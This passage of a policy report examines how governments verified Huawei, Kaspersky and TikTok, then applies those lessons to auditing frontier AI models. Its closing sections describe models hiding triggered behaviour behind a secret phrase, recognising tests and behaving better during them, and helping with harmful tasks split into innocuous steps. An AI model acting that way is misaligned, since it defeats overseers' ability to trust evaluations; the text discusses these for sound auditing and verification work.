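| Updated or replaced by the end of 2019 | 17% |
| Updated or replaced during 2020 | 35% |
| Reached the end of their supported life during 2020 | 23% |
| Still in use, still supported and waiting for repair | 25% |

Huawei and the operators had therefore repaired or replaced 52% of the boards. Another 23% left the programme because they had become too old for support. This reduces the risk only if the operators removed them, because an old board that is still running has the same weaknesses as before. The Board did not say how many were still in place. It also published only percentages, describing the total as very large.

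Even with these gaps, this is one of the clearest records of progress in the scheme. The work kept to the agreed plan even though engineers had to visit many of the boards during a pandemic, which the Board called "remarkable". The Board said that a national-scale risk remained, but that a new flaw in the old system would do considerably less damage than it would have two years earlier. It expected the work planned for 2021 to make the risk manageable.

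### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

Ministers could not be expected to interpret technical details such as the number of OpenSSL copies in a base station, so each year the HCSEC Oversight Board, on the NCSC's advice, turned HCSEC's findings into an overall judgement. The Board judged the risks from Huawei to be "sufficiently mitigated" in 2015 and 2016, and its third annual report to the UK National Security Adviser, published in 2017, reached the same conclusion.

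In 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board said for the first time that it could give "only limited assurance" of this. The NCSC gave two main reasons. HCSEC could not show that the source code it examined matched the software in use, and the outdated operating system showed that Huawei was not managing its components properly. The British strategy assumed that Huawei followed good industry practice and that HCSEC would catch any faults it missed. A team of 40 could not make up for a development process that kept producing basic mistakes.

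The lower grade came mostly from how much more the examiners knew by 2018, not from a sudden decline in Huawei's products. In 2016 the Board had reported fewer basic errors and measurable improvement over five years, though it noted that the code was still below good industry practice. The earlier grade now looks too generous, because HCSEC had not yet been able to check which code was in use and the weaknesses in Huawei's processes went back years.

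"Limited assurance" also did not mean that the networks were about to fail. The HCSEC Oversight Board kept the grade in 2020 but said this did not suggest that British networks were more vulnerable than the year before. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities in the UK, and the operators' network controls made them harder to reach. The NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because HCSEC had studied the existing equipment so closely. If necessary, it could tell Huawei exactly how to repair a product, as it did once in 2019. It expected more trouble with new products, because Huawei's teams worked in such different ways that findings about one product might not apply to another.

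The grades were not numerical, and no score would automatically have restored the earlier grade. In 2019 the HCSEC Oversight Board said it would need significant and sustained evidence of improvement in several products and in successive versions of them, checked by HCSEC and the NCSC, so one good build would not be enough. This was vague, and Huawei could fairly complain that it did not know exactly what it had to achieve. But a fixed target, such as no more than 5% unsafe function calls, would have encouraged more of the renaming that HCSEC had found in the base station.

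The NCSC said that finding so many problems was a sign that the arrangement was working. The examination was working, since it found defects that the government and operators would otherwise have missed. But reducing the risk also depended on Huawei changing its practices.

### Huawei's $2 billion programme

In September 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board, frustrated by a year with little progress, asked Huawei for a plan to fix just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei missed the first deadline of 19 October and got another week. According to the Board, most of the resulting document was a security analysis of the base station's functions, drawn largely from published American guidance. It also described how Huawei's development process was supposed to work, but did little to explain why the actual products were so different. The NCSC and the operators rejected it. Huawei got four more weeks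 and made no substantial progress.

After another letter from the NCSC, Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve engineering across the company. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, explained the programme to employees in an open letter on 27 December 2018. The Board welcomed the money but called it a proposed initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. The NCSC's technical director thought five years was roughly the best anyone could hope for.

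Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) correctly said that the level of assurance was essentially the same as the year before, but the Board had kept the grade low because Huawei had made no material progress on the problems behind it. Huawei also said that its products had been more stable and reliable than the industry average for 30 years. Reliability in normal use doesn't show that a product can resist attack, since a vulnerable base station can run perfectly until someone attacks it. Huawei's call for unified security standards across the industry was a better argument, since HCSEC examined only Huawei's equipment.

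Huawei also quoted the NCSC's view that Chinese state interference had not caused the defects. The evidence fits that view well, since hundreds of stray copies of a public software library look much more like the result of years of careless copying than of a plan to spy. But the NCSC also warned that a range of attackers could exploit these weaknesses, whatever their cause.

By the end of 2019, HCSEC could detect few results from the programme. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei's 5G products were slightly better than its 4G ones but showed no sign of a transformation. The NCSC had not seen a credible plan or a reasonable account of how Huawei would divide the $2 billion. HCSEC had also found significant vulnerabilities in a product that had already gone through the programme. Two years is early to judge a five-year effort, and some of the work may not yet have reached British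 networks, but Huawei had chosen not to share the details with the NCSC.

In 2020 Huawei effectively repaired every vulnerability that HCSEC reported and kept to its schedule for replacing the old operating system. Yet the HCSEC Oversight Board found "no overall improvement" that year towards the quality of engineering and security that the NCSC expected. The board made some allowance for the pandemic, but HCSEC was still finding the same kinds of problems.

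## When governments decided that verification was not enough

In January 2020 the UK government decided to let operators use Huawei's equipment outside the core, up to the 35% cap, even though the HCSEC Oversight Board had given only limited assurance about Huawei for two years running. In July it told them to remove all of the equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It changed its decision because a new American export rule would force Huawei to change how it made its products, and the NCSC doubted that anyone could examine the new ones well enough. HCSEC had not discovered a back door between the two decisions, and Huawei's engineering had not suddenly become worse.

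The United States also decided that inspection was not a sufficient safeguard for Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus maker, or TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, although both had offered to open their software.

### Huawei and the American export rule of May 2020

The earlier American sanctions, of May 2019, had been manageable. In most cases they covered foreign-made equipment only if more than 25% of it was American. Huawei had also stockpiled components, and it replaced many American ones with chips from its design subsidiary, HiSilicon. By December 2019 HCSEC had begun to examine the modified products, and the NCSC thought that it and HCSEC could cope with the changes.

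The rule of 15 May 2020 covered the tools used to make the chips. Any chip factory in the world whose machines derived from controlled American technology now needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips that Huawei had helped design. The rule set no minimum amount of American content, and it applied to chips that Huawei had designed years earlier. It also appeared to stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to HCSEC, which still belonged to a company on the American list.

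The NCSC considered three ways Huawei might respond to the rule. Huawei could ignore it, but the company had said it would not, and the British government and industry would not have accepted the equipment. It could redesign its products around other companies' general-purpose processors, but this would be a major engineering job, and Huawei's record gave the NCSC no confidence that the results would be secure. Or Huawei and its partners could recreate the software and machinery for making advanced chips without American technology, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades.

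Even if Huawei had managed this, HCSEC would have had to examine a whole set of unfamiliar tools built in a hurry. An examiner who cannot trust a compiler cannot fully trust the programs it produces, and the same is true of the tools used to design and make chips. HCSEC had about 40 staff and little prospect of hiring many more. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely hard and "may be impossible".

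The NCSC therefore advised operators not to use the redesigned equipment in 5G. However, in its published analysis, it did not call for removing 5G equipment already in use, which stayed within the mitigation strategy. It also considered removing Huawei equipment from every fixed and mobile network, and judged that this would be far more dangerous than keeping it.

Ministers went further on 5G. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told the Commons that the government would commit to a timetable because members had asked for Huawei's complete removal from 5G, according to StreetGuide's *UK Telecommunications* (2020), a copy of the debate. The technical advice thus explains why operators had to stop buying new equipment, while political pressure helps to explain why they also had to remove equipment that HCSEC had been able to examine. Further sanctions might also have stopped Huawei from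 repairing what it had already sold, which was a practical reason for removal.

### What the removal cost and how far it has got

Dowden said that the British restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion in total, as PoliticsHome reported. The government gave BT and Vodafone more than seven years to comply. The companies had told MPs that they would need at least five, and warned of "signal blackouts" if they had only three, according to Mobile News' *The Science Select Committee delivers last rites to Huawei*.

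The consultancy Strand Consult claims that British costs were well below the operators' forecasts, according to Telepolis' *Miliardy na wymianę chińskiego sprzętu. Operatorzy i analitycy spierają się o koszty*, a Polish article on the similar dispute in the EU. Neither Dowden's figure nor this claim is conclusive, because his figure was a forecast and Strand Consult is a longstanding critic of Huawei. The true cost is also hard to calculate because operators would have replaced some of this equipment by the 2027 deadline without an order.

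The removal became a legal duty only in October 2022, when the government sent a direction to 35 operators. The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* includes these deadlines:

| From | What operators must do |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2022 | Install no more Huawei equipment in 5G, except to maintain what is there |
| 28 January 2023 | Use none in mobile access networks serving listed national security sites |
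| 31 July 2023 | Keep Huawei within 35% of the 5G access network |
| 31 October 2023 | Keep Huawei within 35% of the full-fibre network |
| 31 December 2023 | Use none for core functions |
| 31 December 2025 | Use none of its high-speed transmission equipment in the core |
| 31 December 2027 | Use none anywhere in 5G |

The UK government gave operators 11 extra months to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, according to Comms Business' *Huawei kit removal legal documents handed to operators*. Operators had complained that they couldn't tell which of their equipment the American rule had affected. In *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022), the government kept the immediate ban on using the affected equipment outside fibre networks, but promised that the NCSC would help operators identify it before anyone took enforcement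 action.

Huawei can stay in fixed broadband and older mobile networks, so verification continued after the ban. Since April 2023 operators have had to wait for HCSEC, or a replacement chosen by the minister, to evaluate any Huawei equipment they are still allowed to use and every update to it except emergency patches. The operator then decides whether the equipment is at least as good and as secure as other vendors' equivalents. Operators would probably struggle to make that comparison well, since HCSEC examines only Huawei's products.

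During the government's consultation, Huawei made the related objection that its products received more scrutiny than anyone else's, and that the government could not show they were worse. It also said there was no evidence that sanctions had made its products less reliable. The UK government replied that Huawei's risk came from several factors together, including Chinese law, poor engineering and a large market share, and that equal oversight of all vendors could not manage it. Huawei had a good point about quality, but its argument about reliability was weaker because the NCSC was concerned that nobody would be able to find out whether sanctions had made the products less reliable.

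Little public evidence shows how far the removal has progressed. ITPro, a technology news site, reported that BT missed a key deadline. In October 2024 a minister told Parliament that the only deadlines left were those of 2025 and 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2024). In March 2026 someone asked Ofcom whether the four biggest mobile operators had complied at each stage. Ofcom replied that it did not hold that information (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It collects progress data and reports to the minister, who judges compliance. Ofcom also warned that it might refuse future requests on national security grounds.

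HCSEC has also become much less visible. The Oversight Board's 2021 report was its last public one. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a Telegraph story that Nadine Dorries, who later held Dowden's post, decided to stop publishing. In June 2024 TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported that the government had ended the Board's work and put "stronger departmental governance arrangements" in its place. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a summary of company filings, lists HCSEC's company as active, with accounts up to December 2024 and a further filing a year later. The laboratory is therefore probably still working, but outsiders can no longer read its findings.

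### Australia's exclusion in 2018

Australia kept Huawei out of its 5G networks in August 2018, before operators had built them. It had no equivalent of HCSEC, though Huawei had offered to open one. Officials at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ, instead tried to work out whether any controls would be good enough. Simeon Gilding, who took part, described the exercise in a 2020 article for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. The team asked what it could do to another country if it could legally give orders to that country's 5G supplier. It then wrote pages of measures to stop such an attack and concluded that they would fail.

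The government's announcement did not name Huawei but covered vendors likely to receive foreign government orders that conflicted with Australian law. The government said that no combination of technical controls would sufficiently reduce the risk. It also argued that 5G would move sensitive functions from the core towards the edge of the network, so keeping a vendor out of the core would no longer protect customers.

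British officials disagreed with that last argument. The NCSC's restrictions applied to functions wherever they ran, so an operator that moved a core function into a street cabinet would still have to buy it from another supplier. That is a good answer to the worry about location, but it doesn't help much against Gilding's attacker, who could do a lot of harm just by switching off base stations.

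The Australian ban had costs too. TPG, which was building the country's fourth mobile network with Huawei equipment, abandoned the project in January 2019 after spending about A$100 million, and blamed the ban. But Australia avoided most of the expense of removing 5G equipment later, which the UK incurred because it waited.

### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Antivirus software needs unusually broad access to a computer. It reads every file, deletes some, sends suspicious ones to its maker for analysis, and receives new detection rules several times a day. In September 2017 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. Kaspersky responded the next month with a plan to let outsiders inspect its work, and it opened its first transparency centre in Zurich in 2018.

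At Kaspersky's first centre, approved visitors, mainly officials and business customers, could read the source code of the company's main products, its detection rules and records of how it developed its software. They could also rebuild a program and compare it with the public release, the check HCSEC had struggled to do with Huawei, but they could not take copies away. Kaspersky later opened centres in other countries, moved the processing of many customers' suspicious files to Switzerland, and hired an accountancy firm to audit how it produced updates.

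No visitor has publicly reported finding a back door, but a short visit can cover only a small part of the code, and the detection rules will have changed by the next day. In the best-known incident, in 2014, Kaspersky's software found US National Security Agency hacking tools on the home computer of someone who worked there, and sent copies to the company. Kaspersky confirmed this in 2017 and said its founder had ordered the copies deleted. This required no back door, because antivirus software is supposed to collect suspicious files, and nobody could tell from the source code what people in Moscow would do with them.

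In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus and security software to Americans. The department's public case relied on Russia's power over the company, the software's access to customers' data, and Kaspersky's ability to install malicious code or withhold updates, rather than on proof of past misuse. Kaspersky had proposed that an independent party verify its products and updates, but the department decided that nothing short of a ban would work. The proposal had a serious practical weakness, because a reviewer would have had to approve new detection rules throughout the day, and every delay would have left customers without protection against the latest attacks.

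Kaspersky closed its American business. It had to stop new sales on 20 July and updates on 29 September, and in between it moved roughly a million American customers to UltraAV, another company's product. On many computers, Kaspersky's program removed itself and installed UltraAV without the owner's approval, which alarmed people who had missed the announcement. Kaspersky apparently did this to keep customers protected, but the Commerce Department had been worried about this power to change what ran on their computers. Kaspersky still sells its products and runs transparency centres in other countries.

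### TikTok and Project Texas

TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, spent years negotiating with CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investment for threats to national security, and submitted its final draft agreement in August 2022. Under the plan, known as Project Texas, a separate American subsidiary would control American users' data and keep it on servers run by Oracle, an American software company. Oracle would also inspect TikTok's source code, compile the app and send it to the app stores. This would have solved the problem of binary equivalence, or confirming that the released app matches the inspected code, because Oracle would have built the app from that code itself. The government would have had a say over the subsidiary's directors, and could have shut the app down in the United States if TikTok broke certain terms.

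TikTok started much of this work without waiting for approval, and told the courts that it had spent more than $2 billion. Oracle published no findings about the code, so the public does not know what its inspections found. The most damaging evidence came from ByteDance itself, which admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained journalists' user data while trying to find out who was leaking information to the press. ByteDance said it had dismissed those responsible, but the incident made its promises about data harder to believe.

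In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would effectively ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its American business by 19 January 2025. TikTok sued, arguing that the government had abandoned the negotiations without explaining what was wrong with the draft agreement. The government told the federal appeals court in Washington that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines, and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. At the hearing, a government lawyer added that the code changed 1,000 times a day. The government said it lacked both the visibility and the resources to monitor compliance, and did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith.

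Reading 2 billion lines in three years means reading about 1.8 million lines a day, and by the end much of the earlier work would be out of date. The task was probably easier than the figure suggests, since Oracle could have started with the code that handles personal data and then examined only the changes. But Oracle would have needed to know which code was sensitive, and a dishonest supplier could put something harmful in the rest.

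In December 2024 the appeals court ruled for the government, deferring to the government's judgment that it could not monitor the agreement. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025, relying on the danger that China could collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users. Both courts could decide whether Congress could lawfully choose a forced sale over Project Texas without deciding whether Project Texas would have worked.

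President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 a new joint venture took over much of TikTok's American operation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Oracle stores the data and checks the software, as it would have under Project Texas. The venture licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. Some members of Congress doubt that this satisfies the law, which forbids ByteDance and the venture from cooperating on the algorithm. Oracle now owns part of the business it inspects, which gives it a reason to overlook problems. Parliament had a similar concern in 2013 about Huawei's ownership of HCSEC.

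### Hidden functions and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

All these governments could correctly point out that inspection cannot rule out a hidden function, because no laboratory can try every secret trigger. But this applies to every supplier, and approved suppliers usually receive less examination. No British laboratory has published anything about Nokia or Ericsson comparable to the HCSEC reports. Operators are supposed to test equipment themselves before they sign a contract, but the UK government's *Ofcom security report for the period October 2024 to October 2025* suggests that they are struggling to do this.

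Attackers may not need a hidden function. By December 2024, the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies as victims of Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers linked to the Chinese state. The hackers took records of who had called whom, listened to some calls, and reached systems that the companies use for lawful wiretaps. This happened even though the big American carriers had kept Huawei out of their networks for years.

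In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries reported that the attackers had been using publicly known flaws in products from American companies, including Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks. One of the Cisco flaws dated from 2018. The agencies had not seen the group use any flaw unknown to the manufacturer. The White House said that at one company, a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers.

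Excluding Huawei may still have been useful. Salt Typhoon had to break in, and defenders could repair the flaws and change the passwords. A supplier that cooperated with the Chinese state might give it quieter access that survived both. But Salt Typhoon is good evidence that a country can exclude every Chinese supplier and still lose its call records to China. The NCSC had warned in 2020 that wider cyber threats were the biggest danger to British networks, and that removing Huawei in a rush would make it almost impossible for operators to improve their defences against them.

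### Updates that arrive faster than examiners can read them

An update can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight, as the switch to UltraAV illustrates. The usual response is to examine each update before installing it, as the British direction requires for Huawei. This is feasible for a base station, which can usually run for weeks on an older version. But antivirus software loses much of its value if its rules are weeks old, and an app whose code changes 1,000 times a day would need a permanent team of examiners working almost as fast as its programmers.

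The argument for exclusion is therefore much stronger for some products than for others. It also applies to trusted suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company that many governments use, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Installing updates in stages gives a customer some protection against both accidents and sabotage, while replacing Kaspersky with CrowdStrike alone leaves the customer exposed to accidents.

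### Governments that can give a supplier orders

The UK's case against Huawei relied heavily on Chinese law. The UK government stated that China could require Huawei's employees to follow its orders without the company's knowledge. If so, an honest assurance from Huawei's management would be worth very little, as would an audit of its decisions. Huawei disputed this reading of its relationship with the state.

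One objection is that other governments also compel companies. The United States used its power over technology suppliers to disrupt Huawei's chip production worldwide, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden described American spies intercepting and altering network equipment bound for foreign customers. A country therefore has to consider which governments would want to harm it, as well as which ones could. The UK said that China was already attacking it online, and made no such claim about the United States, Finland or Sweden.

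An operator can still limit the harm a supplier could do if its government ordered it to act against customers. Encryption protects calls even if the base station is hostile, but it can't keep the base station running. Another option is a change of ownership, which is meant to reduce the foreign government's influence while keeping the product in use. TikTok's joint venture attempts this, but it will depend partly on ByteDance as long as it uses ByteDance's algorithm. The risk of compulsion is the best argument for excluding a supplier, because years of inspection may produce almost no evidence about how a company would respond to an order it has not yet received.

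### Dependence before and after exclusion

By July 2019 Huawei had an estimated 44% of the UK's full-fibre access market and 35% of its mobile access market. The UK government feared that these shares would grow until the country could not manage without the company. A supplier in that position could demand higher prices or resist making repairs, and its home government could threaten to cut off support during a dispute.

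Exclusion reduces this dependence but increases others. Without Huawei, the UK had two major suppliers of mobile access equipment, Ericsson and Nokia. For fibre equipment it would have had only Nokia, at least until a newer entrant, ADTRAN, could grow. The NCSC said that in almost any other circumstance it would have recommended against buying new Huawei equipment for either kind of network. But it proposed letting Huawei keep selling fibre equipment for a short transitional period, because it thought relying on a single supplier would be riskier. By 2022 the government was prepared to ban new installations of fibre equipment affected by the American rule, but operators could keep using what they had. The disruption to Huawei's supplies to the UK also came from an ally, the United States, and no inspection of Huawei could have predicted it.

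The case for exclusion is much stronger for new equipment than for equipment already in use. A government that refuses a supplier before building, as Australia did, pays higher prices and loses some competition, but it does not have to dismantle anything. Removing installed equipment takes years and occupies engineers who could be fixing other weaknesses. Meanwhile, operators still need the supplier's updates and someone to check them. A removal order therefore does not end the need for verification, and the UK's order requires it to continue.

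### Signs that an arrangement has stopped working

Delays in giving examiners access are an early warning, and HCSEC had to wait for both Huawei's full source code and its hardware. If the government decides the consequence of a delay beforehand, it doesn't have to guess whether the delay is deliberate. For example, it could forbid operators to install a new version until the examiners have had the complete code for 30 days. This would give the supplier a commercial reason to deliver on time, whatever had caused the earlier delays.

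Recurring faults are more serious than a large number of faults. A government that judged Huawei in 2020 only by the share of faults it fixed would have seen complete success. Governments should also check whether the next product has fewer basic mistakes than the last, and decide how many disappointing versions they will accept before they stop buying.

A verifier also needs the power to refuse a product, or quick access to someone who has that power. HCSEC could only advise operators. The 2022 direction made evaluation compulsory but left the final judgement to the operator, which has a financial interest in the outcome. Visitors to Kaspersky's centres could refuse to buy the software for their own organisations, but had no say over its release. Project Texas would have given the US government the strongest power, a shutdown order, but the government did not believe it would find out about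 violations in time to use it.

Verification can also fail because the work becomes more than the examiners can handle. The NCSC recognised this risk in 2020, before any redesigned equipment had reached British networks, because it could estimate how many unfamiliar tools HCSEC would have to understand. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected the new advice to significantly reduce the number of new products that operators submitted. A lighter workload could give HCSEC time to examine the remaining equipment more thoroughly, or it could make the laboratory harder to staff and more likely to be neglected. Without published reports, nobody outside the government and the companies involved can tell which has happened.

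## What can be checked about an AI model and its developer

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually run their models in data centres rather than supplying customers with equipment or software. The customer's software sends requests to the model over the internet through an interface called an API. Northline could take a base station apart in its laboratory or postpone an update for a fortnight, but it can do neither with a model it uses through an API.

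A language model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, a program sets the weights automatically by having the model predict text or attempt tasks and adjusting the weights slightly each time to make good results more likely. Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. When they deploy the model (make it available to users), they add safeguards such as filters that block harmful questions and answers. They also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text, and may connect the model to tools such as a web browser.

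Each task in verifying an equipment supplier has a counterpart for AI, though the work can be very different:

| Task | Network equipment | AI model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the examined product is in use | Rebuild the program and compare it with a copy from the network | Identify the weights and settings on computers that the developer controls |
| Look inside | Read the source code | Study numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read as instructions |
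| Test behaviour | Send messages and try to break in | Repeat many varied tasks, because the same request can get different answers |
| Judge the supplier's processes | Check coding rules, components and builds | Check training records, safety tests, release decisions and the use of computing power |
| Follow changes | Examine an update before installing it | Detect changes that the developer makes on its own servers |

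### Confirming which model is answering

A model's weights are easier to identify in one way than Huawei's software was. They are stored numbers, so an auditor can hash the files, and any exact copy will have the same hash. But a customer who uses the model through an API has no files to hash, so a dishonest developer could report the audited model's hash while using a different model to answer the customer's queries.

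*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could save money by swapping an expensive model for a smaller one, or for a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely and so needs less memory. The provider might also redirect requests to another version because the first was busy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a possible swap that matters more for safety, in which a developer shows evaluators a cautious version and sells a more useful one. They suggest giving every version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about its design. This would prevent honest confusion like that caused by Huawei's reused version numbers, but a dishonest company could still put the right identifier on the wrong model.

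Customers can examine a model's answers for signs that the provider has swapped it for another, with mixed results. In earlier work, software that learns each model's writing style told different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained such software to separate four models from their quantised copies, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much, because a hidden instruction can make it identify itself as another company's product. A statistical comparison of many answers also did no better than chance when only a fifth of them came from a quantised copy. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

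Checking for exactly matching answers also fails. Even with the randomness in the models' choices switched off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from Cai's own copies of the same models, probably because the chips and software differed. Like HCSEC, auditors therefore have to decide which differences have innocent causes.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from a company called TokenRhythm Technologies, claims progress on detecting providers that occasionally substitute another model for the one they claim to serve. Its method looks for a few answers that would be very unlikely from the claimed model, because an honest provider's unusual settings would instead shift all the answers a little. The company reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few queries. However, the company tested its own method, and a provider that knew about the method might adapt to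 it.

There is good evidence that some sellers misdescribe their models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 model connections from three such services, 11 failed a test of the model's identity and another three differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84%, and the resellers' supposed versions scored about 37%. The findings concern resellers, not the companies that build the models. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a match with a different model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that passing the test does not show that a service will still provide the same model a month later.

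An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can do much better. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the provider and the auditor agree on a seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The auditor then replays a sample of the provider's answers on the trusted copy and measures how far the results diverge from the originals. The seed leaves the provider almost no freedom to vary its answers, so persistent substitution of another model should show up in a random sample. Anyone can already do a version of this with models whose weights are public, but for a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights could run the replay.

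### What secure hardware can establish

Hardware attestation offers stronger evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. If Northline wanted to confirm which model it was using, the process would work roughly like this:

1. The auditors examine a model and publish the hashes of its weights and of the software that runs it.
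2. The developer loads both into the sealed environment, and the chip calculates the hashes again.
3. The chip signs the result with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. Northline checks the signature, compares the hashes with the auditors' list, and sends its requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed environment.

Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows one Nvidia chip running a small Llama model. With 64 requests at once, the chip produced 943 tokens a second with the protection and 971 without it, a loss of less than 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. The largest models run across many chips, where the loss could be larger. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that also runs the safety tests inside the sealed environment, so that users can check that they are dealing with the model that passed. Its prototype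 used Llama-3.1.

Attestation can only show that particular files are running. Those files may still contain a dangerous model, just as binary equivalence could not show that Huawei's code was good. The hashes also have to cover the system prompt and filters, or the developer could change those and still pass. The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer too, which another government might be able to compel. For many countries, this replaces one foreign supplier with another. However, the developer could deceive the customer only if the chip maker cooperated or was careless.

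A provider can produce a cryptographic proof that it calculated an answer from particular weights, without revealing the weights. In principle, this could remove the need to trust the chip. However, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) puts the time needed at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, even for models of the Llama 2 generation. At 200 seconds per token, proving a 500-token answer would take more than a day.

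### Looking inside a model

HCSEC's examiners could point to the line of code where a Huawei programmer had used an unsafe function, but a model's weights contain no such line, because each ability usually depends on many numbers. Researchers instead record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while producing an answer, and look for patterns such as those that accompany lying. They can also alter the activations and see how the answers change.

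Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these methods can uncover dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss completely. But the methods can't show that a model has no hidden abilities. Someone could train a model to behave normally until it meets a secret phrase, and neither asking it questions nor searching its weights can rule this out. Network equipment can also contain hidden functions, but examiners of AI models don't have readable source code to help find them.

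An AI model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program. Examining the data helps evaluators predict what the model may have learned and check whether the developer removed dangerous material as it claimed. But auditors can't practically retrain the model and compare the result with the weights in use. Leading models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train when Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025, and even with the same data, tiny differences in the order of the calculations would probably produce different weights. A developer could therefore hand over an incomplete dataset, as Huawei handed over incomplete code, and the auditors would struggle to notice.

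### Testing behaviour when the model may recognise the test

A model may refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth, whereas a password check gives the same result every time. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 conversations. Evaluators who run 500 tests have about a 61% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 tests, the chance falls to about 5%. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would produce 10,000 harmful ones. Real users will also try things the evaluators never thought of.

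When a model fails to do something dangerous in a test, it is also hard to tell why. The model may lack the ability, it may have refused, or the evaluators may have prompted it poorly. Developers can help by providing a version without the training that makes it refuse, which gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. They can also let evaluators read the model's written reasoning, which often shows whether it refused or tried and failed.

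An evaluation result applies to the whole system that the evaluators tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for changes to the system prompt, filters or tools while the weights stay the same. A model that can only write text might give bad advice about a power station, while the same model with access to the control system could act on that advice. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may help with it when software divides the work into harmless-looking steps.

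Evaluators usually send their test questions to the developer's own servers, where the company could record them and train the next model on them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need as much privacy from the developer as the developer needs from them. Existing arrangements mostly protect the developer's privacy. Huawei, by comparison, could not watch every test at HCSEC.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than usual. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo was concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might help explain the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of realistic situations, but recognises three-quarters of the tests and behaves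 perfectly in those. The evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. They could correct for this if they knew which tests the model had recognised, but the model may not mention its suspicion in its written reasoning.

An AI model may learn during training to detect when it is being tested, without anyone intending it, so even an honest developer can't be sure that its model doesn't do this. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests because engineers designed them to, which an honest company could have promised not to do. Evaluators can make their tests more like ordinary use, search the model's activations for signs that it recognises a test, and compare test results with its behaviour after release. All three methods require more help from the developer than an ordinary customer gets.

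### Judging the developer's processes

The NCSC learned more about Huawei from searching its development database for OpenSSL than from finding many individual flaws. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to examine the whole company, because a careful report on one model can mislead people about the company's overall risk. Developers have many models at once, including early versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. An auditor might find the public chatbot well protected while employees use a stronger model with few safeguards. A thief who copied the weights could also run the model without the filters the auditor had tested.

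Some of the checks resemble those on Huawei. Auditors can repeat a sample of an AI developer's safety tests to see whether it reported them fairly. They can read the records of a release decision and ask several employees separately what happened. They can also investigate whether the developer fixed the causes of past incidents. These checks should reveal carelessness fairly well, though a few interviews may not expose a secret that a small group is determined to keep.

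Compute accounting, the tracking of what a company does with its chips, has no real counterpart in telephone equipment. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, and its records explain 90% of their use over 90 days. The unexplained 10% equals 10,000 chips running for the whole period, which might be enough to train an undisclosed model. The gap could also come from idle machines or poor records. Either way, auditors can ask about the gap, which they would miss if they examined only the models the company chose to show them.

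### What evaluators can conclude from each level of access

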